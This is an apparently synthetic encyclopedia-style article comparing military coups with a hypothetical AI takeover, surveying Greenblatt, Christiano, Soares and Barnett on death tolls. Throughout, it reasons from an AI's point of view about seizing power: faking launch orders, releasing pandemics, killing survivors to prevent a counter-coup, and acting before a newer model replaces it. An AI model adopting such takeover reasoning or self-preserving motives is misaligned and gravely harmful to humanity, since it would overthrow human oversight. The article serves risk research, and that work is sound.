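# Coups as a model for AI takeover: how dictators seize power and why mass killing is rarely their aim

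## Coups, mass killing and the comparison with AI takeover

A coup is an attempt by people inside a government, most often soldiers, to seize control of it. Most coups involve little or no bloodshed, and the new rulers usually govern the population afterward, sometimes brutally. Some writers on AI risk treat this record as evidence about AI takeover, a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power over the whole world rather than one country. They reason that because people who seize a state seldom set out to kill its inhabitants, an AI that seized the world might not either. Other writers think the resemblance is too weak to support that conclusion.

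### What counts as a coup

After comparing the definitions in 14 earlier studies, Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* defined coups as "illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state ..." to remove the sitting chief executive. This excludes lawful pressure, such as a Thai general's advice to his prime minister to resign during mass protests in 2008. It also excludes plots and rumours, which are not overt and which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. The removal of Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979 does not count because the Tanzanian army, a foreign force, drove him out. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 does count, despite the CIA's help, because Iranians carried it out.

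Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup does not depend on how many people die, and they remark that most coup attempts are bloodless. They call an attempt successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 failed by this standard because they lasted only three days.

In a self-coup, a sitting national leader seizes more power. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, describes self-coups as rapid, illegal moves to weaken the institutions that check the leader, and lists 147 between 1950 and 2022. In Syria in 1962, for instance, the assembly voted Khaled el-Azm in as premier, and he dissolved parliament and then sought powers beyond the constitution. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their count because nobody is trying to unseat the leader.

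After seizing power, a new ruler consolidates it by removing rivals and securing obedience. Rulers often do this through purges, in which they dismiss, arrest or kill people inside the regime who might threaten them. South Vietnam's military leaders carried out a purge in December 1964, when they arrested politicians and dissolved the High National Council but left the president in office.

The seizure and consolidation of power can differ greatly in how long they last and the harm they cause. Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973, ending 46 years of democratic rule. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. Chin (2025) recounts in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that it reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands.

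### Selective violence, indiscriminate violence and mass killing

Selective violence targets people for what they have done or what the regime suspects them of doing. An example is arresting a colonel who telephoned the plotters. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2004) defines indiscriminate violence as violence that targets people because they belong to some group, regardless of what they have done. Shelling the colonel's home town would fit this definition.

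Selective violence requires information about individuals, and Kalyvas points out that civilians hold much of that information, so armed groups have to get it from them. Indiscriminate violence doesn't require this information and takes much less effort. But it tends to backfire, because people who may be killed whatever they do gain little by staying out of the fight. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence*, quotes a Chechen fighter who had not wanted to take up arms until a Russian atrocity drove him to it.

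Kalyvas allows that indiscriminate violence is more likely where one side is far stronger than the other, or where resources and information are scarce, although most armed groups eventually switch to selective violence. He is also writing about civil war, where people can join the other side if one drives them away, but a new dictator may face no organised rival for them to join.

Mass killing is the intentional killing of a large number of noncombatants, and each dataset sets its own threshold for "large". The Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass killings, counts cases in which an armed group deliberately causes the deaths of at least 1,000 civilians within a year and targets them as members of a specific group. The targeted group may be an ethnic group, a political party, a class or the residents of certain villages. Forced starvation and forced relocation qualify if the perpetrators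 could have expected widespread death. Genocide is a narrower legal term that requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part.

These thresholds can determine whether a case counts as a mass killing. Chile's dictatorship killed thousands of people, but whether it meets the Early Warning Project's definition depends on how many of them died within a single year. The threshold is also far below the billions of deaths at issue in the AI debate. An AI that killed 2,000 members of one political movement while taking power would have committed a mass killing, but most people who write about AI takeover would consider that outcome very mild.

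### What an AI takeover would be

A misaligned AI is one whose aims go seriously against what its developers intended. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, uses "takeover" only for cases in which misaligned AIs that no human group controls seize effectively all power. This excludes power that the AIs got from humans through deals they then mostly kept. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales similarly has in mind AI systems that disempower humanity by actively seizing power.

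The usual argument that an AI would seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, so a system with goals of its own would have some reason to gather them. Bales sets out this argument but calls it far from decisive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AIs whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and may disempower the people trying to control them.

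Chin offers the 1973 coup in Chile as the historical precedent for a sudden takeover. After covert preparation, a powerful entity with different aims quickly took control from an established system, and the loss was hard to prevent or undo. Chin thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI could conceivably organise something similar remotely. But Chin's AI scenario ends in human extinction through bioweapons and drones, whereas the coup in Chile led to a dictatorship that most Chileans survived.

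Anyone who uses Chile's coup to predict how an AI takeover would go is treating coups as a reference class, a set of past events used to estimate how a new one will go. Coups fit AI takeover only loosely, because coup plotters are insiders by definition and an AI may not be. An AI that already ran parts of a government or an army would resemble them fairly well, while one that attacked from outside would be more like the Tanzanian army that invaded Uganda in 1979.

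### The argument in premises

The case for carrying the lesson of coups over to AI goes like this:

1. Whoever seizes a state wants control of it.
2. Control comes from capturing the posts of command and getting everyone else to give way.
3. Indiscriminate killing adds opponents and costs.
4. An AI seizing power would face the same incentives.
5. So the takeover itself need not kill many people.

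The first premise is close to a definition. The second is less obvious than it sounds, because a country has far more buildings, officials and soldiers than plotters can physically hold. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview with a researcher on the subject, the host Daniel Filan imagines a general who stands up, declares a coup and sits down again. This would presumably achieve nothing, because the rest of the army has to fall in behind the plotters, and everyone else has to believe that defiance is hopeless or deadly. Powell and Thyne report that a 1962 coup attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

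Kalyvas's work supports the third premise, but he allows exceptions. One of them, a steep imbalance of power, complicates the comparison with AI takeover, since a very capable AI might have a greater advantage than any army has had.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Bales suggests that an AI might want power over people to direct their labour, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Dictators want power for similar reasons. Using force would be risky for the AI, because people would plausibly retaliate with whatever other AI systems they still controlled. Redwood Research mentions that sparing people might also help an AI keep human allies during a transitional period.

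Bales also notes that these incentives hold only within a certain range of AI capability. A weak AI could not gain power over people, and a strong enough one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from their anger. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. If AI systems passed through it quickly, or skipped it, the fourth premise would apply only briefly or not at all.

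Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that a takeover *need not* kill many people. An AI could still kill them through error, haste or indifference, and the conclusion doesn't cover what happens after the takeover.

### When people could die

People could die while an AI was seizing power, while it was keeping power, or afterwards, when it used that power to pursue its goals.

Deaths while an AI is seizing power might come from open fighting, from a pandemic the AI released to improve its chances of winning, or from other AIs' failed takeover attempts. Deaths while an AI is holding on to power would occur if its control was incomplete and it killed people because they still posed some threat. Redwood Research counts both as death due to takeover.

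Greenblatt's main concern about the period after a takeover is industrial expansion. An AI building at enormous scale might boil the oceans, or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. He thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI had some motive, even a very small one, to keep people alive. He considers it possible but unlikely that an AI would actively want people dead or altered beyond recognition.

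Coups are evidence about how people seize and keep power, but they offer hardly any evidence about what an AI would do with a planet it already controlled securely. Plotters must take command posts and hold them against rivals, and we can count the people who die in the process. Juntas have also starved and deported people, but none has had an industrial programme that would make its own country uninhabitable, and their members had to live there. The term "mass killing" fits deaths from such a programme badly, because the Early Warning Project's definition centres on actions meant to coerce a population, and people who died as a by-product of an AI's construction would not obviously qualify. Low death tolls in coups could therefore be a good guide to how many people would die while an AI seized power, without showing whether anyone would survive afterwards.

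Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a reply to Greenblatt, that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI or provoke it into exterminating them. If that is right, an AI's plans for after a takeover could determine how bloody the takeover itself would be.

Estimates of the death toll usually give expected deaths, which is the average share of people who die across the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. This figure can mislead. For example, if there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies and a 50 percent chance that no one does, expected deaths are 50 percent, even though half of humanity does not die in either outcome.

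### Losing control without dying

A takeover that killed nobody could still end human control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, permanent disempowerment and a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers as separate endpoints. It defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course with no realistic way to get it back, though people might stay alive and even prosper.

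Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is damage to their ability to build a good life, such as by getting food and shelter or forming social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation. A dictatorship can thoroughly dominate and incapacitate people, but no coup has caused disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, which rules out even government by the whims of a single human. When a junta takes over, most citizens lose their say, but some humans keep theirs. Juntas also fall, as Chile's did after 17 years, whereas an AI need not age or die.

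Disempowerment does not require a seizure of power either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes work by Kulveit and colleagues on a gradual version, in which AI displaces people until they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Coups are a poor model for this process because nobody plots it and power does not change hands on a particular day.

Opinion on the comparison with coups divides three ways. Greenblatt and others think an AI could plausibly seize power and leave most people alive, though Greenblatt guesses that about half of humanity would die in expectation once later dangers are included. Critics reply that a dictator needs subjects and an AI would not. They add that survivors could build a rival superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as *But why would the AI kill us?* warns. Others, including Davidson, focus on AI-enabled coups, in which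 a person or small group seizes power by using AI systems in place of human supporters.

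## The view that an AI could seize power and spare most people

Greenblatt makes his case for the comparison with coups mostly in replies to readers of the notes he wrote for Redwood Research in 2025. One reader thought an AI might take over by hacking weapons systems or faking launch orders to start a nuclear war, then rebuilding with whatever robots and factories it had left. Greenblatt answered that even a large nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a quarter of all people. He was also "moderately persuaded" by an argument that coups typically kill a much smaller share of a country's population. He told another reader that coups are "surprisingly bloodless", that plotters often do best by keeping them that way, and that he thinks the same applies to AI.

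He concedes that the comparison with coups is limited, because indiscriminate killing does little for human plotters but might help an AI. He therefore starts with a fairly low estimate of deaths based on coups, then adjusts it for the ways an AI could gain from killing. He guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people in expectation, or roughly two billion.

### Why an AI might hold back

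One reader of the notes argued that nearly any misaligned AI would gain from killing most people, unless it was so powerful that it could ignore them. In this reader's view, an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and once it had enough robots, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

Greenblatt doubts this because people could respond, and because an AI could build up control slowly. His example is *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast in which AIs gradually gain power and, in one ending, kill nearly everyone. He argues that the AIs have more or less won by then, so the killing barely changes their chances. Killing many people earlier would have made the outcome less predictable and risked a stronger response, and the AIs could have waited instead.

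As in the civil wars that Kalyvas studied, the killing would create opponents. People who trusted the AIs, and might have kept giving them power, would learn that the AIs were dangerous.

Greenblatt also suggests that even if killing 30 percent of people improved an AI's chances of seizing power, killing 90 percent might not improve them much further.

An AI might need some people too. A commenter on Greenblatt's post *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict* suggested that an AI could depend on loyal humans early in a takeover for physical jobs that its robots couldn't do well. The commenter added that mass killing isn't necessarily easy and that attempting it could create a lot of extra opposition. But the commenter also found it plausible that killing a large fraction of people would raise an AI's chances of success at least slightly, and wasn't sure whether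 practical considerations favored mass killing overall.

These reasons apply best to an AI that is growing stronger and can wait. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would find it harder to ensure victory otherwise. He also thinks mass death becomes more likely with many rogue AIs in different situations, since only one of them has to benefit from a pandemic.

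### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's figures all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over, and they cover people alive today. His definition of death includes cases where an AI alters someone so heavily, without their informed consent, that they become an extremely different person. It excludes cases where an AI scans someone's brain and runs the person as software, provided that the person agreed or would be fine with it on reflection. He defines extinction as every human dying, in this sense, because of the takeover and within 300 years of it.

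Survival can therefore be quite grim. Greenblatt says that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might put them in shelters while it boiled the oceans. Those people would count as survivors, but they would be much worse off than most people are after a coup.

He considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die (including the 15%); about 30% of people die in expectation |
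| AIs that want people dead, or altered beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

He works out the figure for industrial expansion in the most detail. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because someone else, such as aliens they meet later, would reward them for it. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight reason isn't enough, for instance because several AIs are racing each other. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70 percent chance that a slight reason exists and is enough.

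He raises this a little because he gives a 30 percent chance that the AIs have a much stronger reason to keep people alive, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

To get the overall chance of extinction, we can multiply together the chances of avoiding it from each cause, and subtract the result from one:

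1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22

Greenblatt gives about 25 percent, which is close enough for inputs this rough. The multiplication assumes that the causes are independent. This matters only for the 4 percent, because his 5 percent for the takeover is already conditional on industrial expansion not killing everyone. An AI that wanted people dead would presumably not build them shelters either, so these cases probably overlap with the others. The total would be about 19 percent if they overlapped completely and about 23 percent if they never did.

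For expected deaths, Greenblatt adds the people who die in the outcomes that fall short of extinction. He thinks about 35 percent of people die in those outcomes on average:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't break down the 35 percent, but his other figures give a similar total. Leaving out extinction, industrial expansion kills about 14 percent of people in expectation. Those deaths all occur in the 85 percent of outcomes where it doesn't kill everyone, so it kills an average of about 16 percent of people in those outcomes. The same calculation for the takeover itself gives about 21 percent. If the two risks are independent, a person has about a 66 percent chance of surviving both, so about 34 percent of people die. AIs that want people dead would add a little more.

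The record of coups is relevant mainly to the last row of the table. If the takeover itself killed nobody, Greenblatt's figures for the other two causes would still imply that about a third of humanity dies, so someone could accept everything he says about coups and still expect an AI takeover to lead to billions of deaths.

In the comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad, from 25 percent to perhaps 35 percent. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. It isn't clear whether he meant extinction from industrial expansion alone. If he did, and the other parts of the estimate stay the same, the overall chance of extinction rises from 22 percent to about 32 percent.

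His comments on the AIs' motives vary too. In one he gives a roughly 50 percent chance that an AI would be slightly kind in a way that makes it want people alive. In the comment with the revised figures, he gives about 35 percent that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He relies more on the possibility that someone else would offer the AI something in return for sparing people.

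None of these numbers comes from a model or a dataset. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also thinks the difference between an expected toll of 25 percent and one of 90 percent probably shouldn't change what anyone does, because humans lose control of the future in either case.

### A toll of nearly everyone or hardly anyone

Levin expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people on average, but thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill a share such as 35 or 50 percent. A crash kills half the people on board only within a narrow range of speeds and angles. Levin thinks an AI would similarly kill half of humanity only if its capabilities and intentions fell within a narrow range.

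Before assuming a takeover, Levin gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 percent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He doesn't show how he gets from there to 89 percent. But the number comes out if none of the 63 percent involves a takeover, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle group:

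(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If Levin did it that way, his estimate gives no weight to a takeover that kills hardly anyone, which is the outcome the comparison with coups is supposed to make plausible. The airliner analogy doesn't justify leaving this outcome out. The analogy is a reason to doubt a middling death toll, and a nearly bloodless takeover fits it as well as extermination does. Levin's case against such a takeover has to depend on his other arguments, such as his claim that people would fight back.

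### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a similar number two years before Greenblatt. In a 2023 reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a chance more like 50 percent than 99 percent. His figure is the probability that billions of people die, while Greenblatt's is the average share of people who die.

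Christiano's other published guesses fit this view. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of one, which implies that most people would die in half of takeovers. He told readers to treat such numbers as having half a significant figure.

He reaches this view without relying on coups. He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing from it. He considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI fighting a rival may be unable to risk even a few days' delay to protect people. He also worries that a weak AI might threaten people and carry out its threats, or have no way to protect itself from them except by killing them. Some AIs might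 also want things that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

Christiano and Greenblatt both expect more killing from weak AIs than from strong ones, and both think human survival depends heavily on whether AIs care about people at least slightly. Their estimates are similar, but they share so much of their reasoning that this isn't strong evidence that the estimates are right.

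### Barnett's argument that AIs would gain power lawfully

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, doubts that AIs would attempt a coup. He agrees that they will probably end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but he thinks they would do better to get it by working, trading and gaining legal rights than by force.

His argument compares what an AI would gain by trying to take over the world and steal everyone's property with what it would gain by getting very rich within the law. Even an easy takeover would make sense only if the AI gained more from it than from trade. If the lawful route would give an AI 99 percent of what it could get by conquest, even a 2 percent risk of losing everything would make conquest the worse choice.

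Barnett thinks the extra gain from conquest may shrink as AIs grow stronger, because humans would be easy to defeat but have little worth taking and pose little threat. He points out that Jeff Bezos has no reason to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect himself. AIs might also want secure property rights for their own protection, since newer models will eventually make each of them obsolete. Barnett compares this to how people would worry about their own old age if the state confiscated the wealth of everyone over 80.

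Barnett also objects that writers who imagine "the AI" launching a coup treat what may be a billion copies of a model as a single agent. Like human plotters, those copies would have to coordinate, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards.

The replies to this are fairly strong. One commenter answered that an AI can copy itself millions of times, and the copies would have very similar values because they run on basically the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An AI might therefore be able to predict what its copies would do, an advantage no junta has had, since coup plotters have to worry that a colonel they approach will report them.

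Another reply was that AIs might not earn as much as Barnett supposes, because people could train other AIs to compete with them and drive down their pay. And if human labour became worthless, the only things left to take from people would be their land and capital. One commenter compared this to the enclosures in England, when landowners fenced off land that villagers had used in common.

Barnett called one argument for a sudden, violent takeover significantly stronger than the others he had heard. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it soon may have only a short time to use its power. It also might not trust a lawful settlement, because a government could tax away the fortunes of AIs that owned nearly all capital but had no vote. Barnett proposes giving AIs legal rights and making institutions flexible enough that AIs have alternatives to a coup. But his prediction then depends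 partly on governments adopting his recommendation, and they may not do so in time.

Even if Barnett is right, people could survive but lose control. He allows that human influence might eventually decline until people were as dependent on AIs as stray dogs and cats are on us, though he thinks people might also keep up by enhancing their own minds. He has less reason than most to find the loss of control alarming, since he thinks unaligned AIs have moral value comparable to that of humans (*Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*).

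His scenario also falls largely outside Greenblatt's estimate, which covers only AIs that seize power.

### Making a takeover less violent

If the death toll of a takeover is this uncertain, people might be able to lower it. Greenblatt proposes this as an aim in its own right in *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict*. Even an AI that cared a little about people might fight a war that killed hundreds of millions or billions of them if that made it easier to win. The obvious way to prevent such a war is to prevent takeover, but Greenblatt thinks it may also be possible to make a bloodless coup more likely than a bloody revolution, or to make less lethal ways of taking over easier than more lethal ones.

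Greenblatt is most excited about negotiation. But an AI may gain a great deal from striking first without warning, and opening talks would give that advantage away. He suggests that the talks could stay secret from the rest of the world. Humans could also commit in advance to give up a large share of control under certain conditions, so that a proxy contest would replace a real war. He is unsure whether any of this would work.

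He also explains why few people have tried. Many people who work on AI risk care mostly about the very long-run future, which a bloodless takeover could ruin about as thoroughly as a bloody one. The difference would still be enormous for people alive at the time.

An AI that seized power without killing anyone might still kill people afterwards to rule out a counter-coup. One commenter argued that an AI that cared about human welfare only 0.1 percent as much as its other aims would spare people only if it were 99.9 percent confident that they posed no threat to those aims. People might find a flaw in its security or build a new AI on chips it didn't control, and the commenter couldn't see how they would convince it that they weren't planning a counter-coup.

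Another commenter suggested that the AI could watch everyone instead. A reply tested this idea by assuming an AI that could process 10<sup>16</sup> tokens, or fragments of words, in six months. Divided among 8 billion people, that is about five tokens per person per minute, far fewer than people say in a conversation. If the AI watched only the most capable tenth of the population, it could process about 50 tokens a minute for each person. An AI with limited computing power might therefore find it hard to replace killing with surveillance, at least early on, though this would become easier as it built more computers.

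Later work mostly treats negotiation as a way to prevent takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals with early misaligned AIs that secretly pursue their own aims. Their cooperation could help people stop takeover attempts by more dangerous AIs that come later. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* also explores whether cooperation could reduce the risk of takeover, and one idea in the discussion of it is to promise AIs help with any harmless long-term goals they have. One worry raised there is that an AI under human control has little bargaining power, since people can wipe its memory and rerun the conversation until they learn what it was willing to reveal.

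*Should AIs be encouraged to cooperate* responds to a story in which the first AI strong enough to attempt world conquest kills most people, mainly because it fears that other AIs will soon become dangerous to it. The author gives less than a 5 percent chance that a leading AI will want to attempt this within ten years, but still wants to nudge AIs toward cooperating with one another. Such cooperation could affect the death toll more than talks with humans would, if Christiano is right that war between AIs is the most likely way for people to die.

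## The view that the comparison fails because an AI needs no subjects

Critics of the comparison generally accept that coups kill few people, but they object that human plotters avoid mass killing for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. A general who takes over a country wants people to govern and foreigners to trade with, but an AI might not want either.

The best-known writers on this side are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, explains that in their 2025 book of that name, the two expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in a critical reply called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, restate the rest of the thesis, which is that AIs trained with anything like today's methods will have preferences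 very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares write about superintelligence in general. Most objections to the coup comparison in particular come from readers of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research.

### Controlling a government and controlling the governed

One of those readers told Greenblatt that he was confusing control of the government with control of the people. Plotters seize the government because they want to rule the people, so every person they kill leaves them with fewer people to rule. An AI with no wish to rule anyone would not have this reason to avoid killing. If that's right, the fourth premise of the argument from coups, that an AI would face the same incentives as human plotters, is false.

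Greenblatt had already answered a shorter version of this objection. He pointed out that rulers need very few citizens where most of a country's wealth comes from minerals. His own explanation for the low death toll of coups is that indiscriminate killing does little for plotters. That could be true even if the plotters had no use for the population, but it applies to AI only if an AI would gain little from such killing.

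Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI wanted something people provide, it could almost always get it more efficiently some other way. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI that cares about symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make a lot of wheels, but instead of keeping people around, the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical or build factories that made symmetrical objects faster. Even if its odd idea of symmetry ranked humans very highly, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

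They compare this to chickens. People have no better source of eggs than hens, so there are plenty of hens, but many live in factory farms. Some modern chickens grow such large breasts that they can't walk. Being useful to someone more powerful is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, and it may not last. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses exist because some people like having them around.

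All of this describes an AI that already has extraordinary technology. According to The Spectator, the book accepts that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. So both sides can agree that an AI would depend on people for a while, but they disagree about how long. The answer depends on whether machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories by themselves when the AI tried to take over. If they couldn't, killing everyone would remove the workers the AI needed to keep running.

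### Sanctions and lost trade

Another reader had a good answer to Greenblatt's point about minerals. Even a junta that wants only the mines has to sell the minerals, and it knows that mass murder would bring sanctions. The reader added that plenty of regimes have faced sanctions after killing only a few thousand people. This would explain why rulers who hardly need their citizens might still hold back from mass killing. But an AI that took over the whole world would have no foreign customers or governments to worry about.

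Sanctions didn't stop the regimes in these examples from killing people, so sanctions can't be the whole reason that coups are usually bloodless.

A commenter on Soares's post replied that AIs could trade with humans, and that it isn't clear why AIs would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with us. In the post, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners, or into drones that didn't ask for payment.

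Soares also doubted that aliens were as likely as Greenblatt believed to pay an AI to keep humans alive. In a reply on Twitter, he called this outcome rather specific and expected most versions of it to involve a step that most people would call death, such as an AI storing copies of people and selling them to aliens later.

Trade with humans matters most before a takeover is complete. An AI that had captured one country might still need chips, electricity or money from people elsewhere, and killing that country's population would warn everyone else. If it could take control everywhere at once, nobody would be left to impose sanctions. So the two sides disagree partly about whether an AI would take power in stages, while people outside its control could still withhold something it needed.

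### People as a remaining threat

An AI with no use for people would still need a reason to kill them. Soares gives two in his post about an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity.

One reason an AI with no need for subjects might kill people is its demand for resources. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day, though he warns that he hasn't done the calculation in years. If the AI left the biosphere alone but enclosed the sun to capture its energy, everyone would freeze.

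Soares's other reason, which is closer to the concerns of a new dictator, is that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. Humanity alone might stand no chance against the AI, but a second superintelligence could be a real problem for it. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than making everything the AI builds robust against an unknown rival, and much easier than monitoring everyone, since people would try to get around the monitoring.

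Dictators face dangerous survivors too, and often purge them. An AI might do something similar, since building a superintelligence takes chips, electricity and rare expertise, which most people lack. Seizing the data centres and detaining some engineers would remove much of the threat, but not all of it, because people could hide chips and teach one another.

How much of this threat an AI would tolerate depends on how much it wanted people to live. The commenter who brought up 99.9 percent confidence was making this point, and the arithmetic is fairly simple. Let *v* be the value the AI puts on human survival, as a fraction of the value of everything else it wants. Let *p* be the chance that people, if left alive, would overthrow it and leave it with nothing. If the AI can kill everyone without risk, it gets everything else it wants, which we can count as 1. Sparing people is better only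 if

(1 − *p*)(1 + *v*) > 1

For small values, this means *p* must be less than about *v*. An AI that cares about people 0.1 percent as much as everything else would need the risk to be below about 0.1 percent.

Another commenter thought an AI could easily manage this. If it gave people a thousandth of its resources, it would still have about a thousand times as much as they had and wouldn't lose a war. It could also redesign its software and hardware from scratch to remove the weaknesses people knew about.

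The answer was that a superintelligent AI wouldn't be omniscient. Prisoners escape even though guards control nearly everything around them. An AI with copies across the solar system might need a way to update them all, and people could look for a flaw in it. Even if the AI proved that the code was secure, surrounded the machines with robot armies and constantly searched for possible attacks, people might still think of one it had missed.

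This reasoning also counts against the expectation that many AIs will share power. Another participant pointed out that an AI that couldn't tolerate living humans could hardly tolerate another superintelligence, which would be much more dangerous. The AIs would betray and exterminate one another until only one remained. One reply accepted this as a reason to expect a single AI to end up in charge. But if AIs could coexist by monitoring one another, they could presumably monitor people too.

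Christiano replied to Soares that he thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against people using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it. Another commenter suggested that running several superintelligent police AIs for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive.

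If Christiano is right, an AI that cared about people 0.1 percent as much as everything else would have no good reason to kill them once it was secure. An AI that cared a ten-billionth as much would spare them only if doing so carried far less risk. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt accepts something similar about the takeover itself, where he thinks an extremely small wish to keep people alive probably wouldn't do much to reduce deaths from the fight for power.

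The inequality above also assumes that killing people carries no risk, which Greenblatt denies. If *q* is the chance that trying to kill people ruins the AI, sparing them is better when *p* − *q* is less than about *v*. So if the attempt is riskier than sparing people, even an AI that doesn't care about them at all should spare them, at least for now.

Much of the dispute is over these two probabilities. Soares thinks living humans are a risk worth removing and would be comparatively easy to remove. Greenblatt thinks that killing them would often be riskier than sparing them while an AI is still gaining power, and Christiano thinks a secure AI would have almost nothing to fear from them. None of the three can measure either probability. Both would change as the AI grew stronger, so it might spare people for years and still kill them later.

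Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that *v* would be above zero in any useful sense. Soares told Greenblatt that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that the people alive today probably wouldn't satisfy them best. Yudkowsky concedes in *Transcript*, a Q&A with the podcast Bankless, that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount to spare us, but he thinks building in that much care is basically as hard as building in complete care.

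Soares and Greenblatt disagree partly about what counts as killing people. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But if the AI then built an optimised imitation of humanity, he would still say that it had killed us. Under Greenblatt's definition of death, some people whose minds an AI runs as software are not dead. Soares also welcomed what he took to be their shared conclusion, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave people something like zoo animals.

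### Weak AIs and AIs in a race

One of Greenblatt's readers argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity might find mass killing safer than leaving people free to respond. The reader added that a takeover without extinction seemed plausible only if one AI became so powerful, so quickly, that it could ignore people. Greenblatt and others who expect more gradual progress consider such a sudden jump unlikely. If the reader is right, their forecasts seem to imply a bloodier takeover.

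I think this is the most damaging of the objections to the comparison with coups, because it uses assumptions that Greenblatt largely shares.

His point about AIs that can wait applies here too. Gradual progress means an AI has to worry about people for longer, but it also gives the AI more ways to win without fighting them.

An AI may not be able to wait if it has rivals. Another reader argued that when several misaligned AIs exist, each has an incentive to take over as quickly as possible, even if the plan is risky, because another AI with different goals could launch its own coup at any moment. Christiano has a similar worry about war between AIs, but Soares relies on it less because he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

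Rival AIs might also cooperate against people. One commenter on Soares's post compared them to colonial powers, which constantly fought each other while conquering everyone else, and expected the AIs to eventually settle their differences by negotiation. Cooperation could make the takeover less hurried, but colonial conquest is a grimmer precedent than a coup because settlers often wanted the land more than the people living on it.

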